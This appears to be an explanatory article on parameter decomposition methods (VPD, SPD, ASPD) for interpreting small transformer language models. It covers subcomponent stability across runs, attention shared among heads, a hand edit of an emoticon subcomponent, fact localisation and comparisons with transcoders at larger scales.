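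One way to test whether these subcomponents are the model's own parts, rather than one of many possible ways to divide it, is to change how many are available. With the number available ranging from half to four times the original, VPD used about 6,500 to 7,000 each time (by a slightly different count). This suggests that VPD doesn't split parts into narrower ones just because more subcomponents are available.

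Training from different random starting points produced only partly similar subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions, 0.52 for reading directions and only 0.28 for the two together. These values are higher than the 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01 for untrained subcomponents, but many individual subcomponents have no close counterpart in another run. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a claim that one subcomponent stores a piece of information holds only relative to a particular run.

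### Attention computations spread over several heads

A head can do several jobs, as Ahmad and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. VPD gives evidence of the reverse, a single job shared among several heads. The query matrix in this model has 768 rows, 128 for each of its six heads. A query subcomponent therefore reads one direction in the residual stream and writes a separate piece of its output, $u_c^h$, to each head $h$. Apart from scaling and the rotation for token position, the attention score in head $h$ is

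$$\text{score}^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,(u_c^h \cdot u_{c'}^h)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j),$$

where $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. Each term is the contribution of one pair.

In the second layer, the largest query subcomponent is needed on 97 per cent of tokens and the largest key subcomponent on almost 100 per cent. Together they direct attention to the last few tokens in several heads. An ablation supports the claim that they act across heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had been attending to them, while removing any other query subcomponent in the layer made almost no difference. Most query and key subcomponents also have some weight in every head, but this is weak evidence because nothing in the method pushes those weights to zero.

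The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at a different range in each head. Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", mostly within one head. This pair is a crude detector and sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

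### Grouping subcomponents by description length

A mechanism may need several subcomponents in different matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a way to group them. It looks for the grouping that gives the shortest description of which parts the model needs. If the model needs group $i$ on $s_i$ tokens, and that group contains $r_i$ subcomponents, the total cost for $k$ groups is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i).$$

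The first term measures how much information it takes to name a group each time the model uses it, and the second measures how much it takes to describe the group's contents. The experimenter chooses $\alpha$ to set the balance between them.

Suppose there are about 1,000 groups, so that naming one takes 10 bits. The model needs each of two subcomponents on 100 tokens, and needs both on 90 of them. Describing them separately takes $200 \times (10 + \alpha)$ bits. A merged group would be needed on 110 tokens and would take $110 \times (10 + 2\alpha)$ bits, which is fewer if $\alpha$ is below 45. If the model needed both on only 50 tokens, merging would save bits only if $\alpha$ were below 5.

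One of the resulting groups responds to opening angle brackets and has subcomponents in the value matrices of two different layers. But the method counts only subcomponents that the model needs at the same token position, so it would miss the link between a query at one position and a key at another, which induction heads rely on. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups because they could usually interpret subcomponents individually.

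### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent has one clear role, changing what it writes should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons. Several subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. The researchers replaced the writing direction of one of these subcomponents with a multiple of the unembedding vector for "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

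This edit, like a ROME edit, changes a matrix by a single rank-one component, but it reuses a reading direction that the decomposition already found.

The edit wasn't especially precise. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA adapters trained on the same matrix to produce the same change. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and in other text. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately chose a favourable case, since the model has a few subcomponents that seem to deal only with emoticons.

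### Does any subcomponent hold a fact?

The VPD case studies cover pronouns, brackets, emoticons and attention patterns, which are more like general rules, and none tests a particular fact. The subcomponents for "princess" come closest, but one of them also responds to many female names and to some scientific text.

The closest result for a fact comes from the earlier method, SPD. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied it to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original weights greatly reduced the probability of the right sport and had little effect on unrelated examples. For Bryant, the effect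 was largest when they suppressed one direction for the first name and one for the surname. GPT-2 could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the network stored these facts. But the subcomponents might instead help the model recognise the name before it recalls anything about the person, as the first layers of Pythia 2.8B did for athletes. Checking whether GPT-2 could still give Bryant's nationality after the same edit would help separate the two explanations. The decomposition also had to reproduce only two sentences, which did not require separating his sport from anything else the model associates with his name.

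### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the main alternative for dividing an MLP layer's computation into small parts. They replace the layer with a new, wider network, while VPD keeps the original layer and switches off parts of its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method in its usual way and replaced all four MLP layers. VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them.

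This comparison favours VPD because VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually learn to copy each layer's output. VPD's advantage disappeared when the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too. With 16 active features per layer, the better transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with up to 0.42 for VPD.

But those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. Swapping these conditions raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 for the first kind and by 1.6 to 2.2 for the second. They had apparently learned to rely on error-free inputs or to compensate for one another's errors, instead of copying what each layer does. VPD's loss rose by only 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition, which makes it a more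 trustworthy account of the original weights, though not a more accurate substitute for them.

### Prospects for larger models

The network that predicts causal importance in the VPD experiment has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. It trained on 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the language model. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, training this network alone took about twice as much compute as training the language model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need an even larger network.

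*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tests VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models. It uses an intruder test that gives a language model four texts that activate one subcomponent and one text that activates a different subcomponent, and the model has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing has an accuracy of 0.2.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
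|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, also trained on the matrix's own output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

ASPD ties each subcomponent to one feature of the model's activations, similar to a sparse autoencoder feature, and switches the subcomponent on only when that feature is active. It learns to reproduce the matrix's own output, so training doesn't require backpropagation through all the later layers. A transcoder is a special case in which the same vector determines both when a subcomponent is active and what it reads from its input.

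ASPD's subcomponents also allowed more precise edits than VPD's. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the ASPD subcomponents most closely linked to a chosen feature affected that feature, relative to other features, 6.7 times as much as removing random subcomponents. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9, no better than chance.

These results are discouraging for VPD, but they don't settle whether it can scale. Cao and colleagues trained VPD themselves, with 9 to 32 subcomponents per rank of the matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues used fewer than five per rank, and they advise against a large excess. The excess may not explain the poor scores, though, since VPD did best on GPT-2, where the excess was largest.

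ASPD also omits two of VPD's central requirements, that the subcomponents add up to the original weights and that the model still work when any combination of the unneeded ones is removed. Cao and colleagues found that the corresponding loss terms had mixed or negative effects on their scores. ASPD's subcomponents are easier to interpret and edit, but there is less reason to think they reflect how computation is divided within the original matrix.

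A complete decomposition of a frontier model therefore looks a long way off. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from complete explanations of neural networks, which had proved difficult, toward safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months.

Parameter decomposition could still be useful for narrower questions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model for only one kind of text, or decomposing only the change in its weights from fine-tuning. Decomposing that change in a model like the ones Nief and colleagues taught about invented films could test whether each new fact gets its own subcomponents or shares them with the others.
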